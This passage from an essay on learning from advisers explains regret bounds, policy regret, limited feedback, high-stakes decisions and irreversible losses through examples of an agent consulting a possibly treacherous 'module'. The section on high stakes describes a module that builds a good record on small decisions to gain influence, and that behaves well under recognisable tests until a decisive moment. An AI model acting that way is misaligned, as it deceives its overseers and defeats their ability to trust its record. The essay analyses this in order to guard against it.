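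Her own judgement, which is right 60 per cent of the time, is now her best adviser. If she keeps it on her list, the weights limit her to about 423 mistakes, even if the module knows her algorithm and can work out every weight. This limit holds only if the module cannot foresee her random choices. Another part of her mind may be able to predict a choice she makes "at random" in her head, so she should use a real coin or dice.

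### When the module reacts to being overruled

The regret bound compares the agent with what her advisers actually said. This can be the wrong comparison if overruling the module changes its later advice.

Suppose a module answers every question correctly until the agent first overrides it, and then answers at random. An agent who always followed it would make no mistakes. An agent who uses Hedge will probably override it early on and then learn to rely on her own judgement, making about 400 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. Her regret, as usually defined, is small because the module's actual answers were no better than hers. This definition ignores how her choices affect the module's answers, so it leaves out the good advice she would have received if she had never overridden it. The rocket agent's commitment to refuse treacherous designs worked through this effect, by changing what the module sent.

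*Policy regret* accounts for these reactions. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) cites a result by Arora, Dekel and others that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. The example suggests why. Another module might answer at random until she overrides it, then correctly from then on. At the first disagreement she can't tell which kind she has, so either following it or overriding it could spoil all the later advice.

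Camara and colleagues also warn that a well-informed party can use its information selectively, depending on what the other side does. They compare it to a hare with an hour to cover a mile, which can run in circles and still finish. A module with much better information than the agent could have a respectable record while holding back a lot of what it knows. If the module's advice doesn't depend on the agent's choices, the two kinds of regret are equal, so the bound of 19 applies to both.

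### Seeing only one outcome

To use Hedge, an agent also needs to know what each adviser's recommendation would have led to. If she sees only the result of the option she takes, she faces the hot stove effect, so she must sometimes follow the adviser with the worse record to keep that record up to date.

This makes learning slower. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Cosa and Eliáš for problems in which an agent moves between states at a cost and can consult only one adviser per round. Regret grows roughly as the best adviser's total cost to the power of two thirds, whereas it can grow as the square root when the agent sees every adviser's losses. If the best adviser's total cost is 1,000, regret is 100 in the first case and about 32 in the second, ignoring constants.

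Feedback can also be limited because advice costs money. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner who can buy an expert's answer and correct it instead of following it, much as the agent corrected Alice's rain forecasts. The learner finds out how to correct the expert only from the answers it buys. Under the paper's assumptions, its regret still grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If correcting the expert brings a steady average gain, the total gain eventually exceeds the losses from learning how to do it.

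### Good behaviour until the stakes are high

The bound of 19 assumes that no single loss can exceed 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that such bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible losses.

Suppose an agent faces 999 decisions worth 1 each and a last one worth 1,000. The module is right on all the small ones, and her own judgement is wrong on 400 of them. By the last decision she is almost certain to follow the module. If it then misleads her, she will have lost about 1,010. She would have lost only 400 if she had relied on her own judgement throughout and it had been right on the last decision. Her algorithm's guarantee still holds, because with losses of up to 1,000 the bound is about 18,600, far more than the 1,999 at stake.

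A module that plans ahead has a reason to give good advice on small decisions, because doing so gains it influence over large ones. But an advisor with a good record can also fail on a large decision without planning to, as an experienced fire commander might at his first skyscraper fire.

The agent can reduce the danger by limiting which decisions she uses the record for. If she uses the weights only for decisions worth up to 10, the bound over 1,000 of them is about 186. She can keep a separate record for large decisions, but it will grow slowly, and a module that can recognise a test may behave well until the decision that matters to it. For a decision much larger than any before it, she needs some other reason to trust the module, or a limit on how much it can make her lose.

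### Losses that cannot be undone

Low regret is possible if an agent can make up for early mistakes later. Nearly all of learning theory assumes that she can, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what happens when she can't. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high for ever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low for ever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and she can't undo her choice. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they measure only how well she acts from her current position. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since nothing she could do there would be better.

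One remedy is to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent who can ask a mentor for help and wants to get through every round without a catastrophe. Her overall chance of success is the product of her chances in each round, so if she is 99.9 per cent safe each time, she has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, she can also learn it when they aren't, and ask less and less often.

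The 2025 paper extends this to an agent who also wants high rewards. She asks the mentor for help when her situation is unlike any she has seen, and otherwise relies on what she learned in similar ones. Over time, her average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which she asks for help.

Learning can be very slow if situations differ in many ways. The bound on her total shortfall over *T* rounds grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, the bound is 1,000 for one dimension and about 6,600 for ten.

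The mentor must also be worth copying, because the result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the buyer treated a module with harmful aims as her mentor, she would learn to harm herself. She would do better to ask her lawyer, or someone who has run a similar business for years.

An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to decline. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent who chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one that can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, she can learn which risks are worth taking by taking them only in fairly familiar situations. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, she has no safe way to explore, and low regret is impossible. A buyer who could lose everything on her first business may be in that position.
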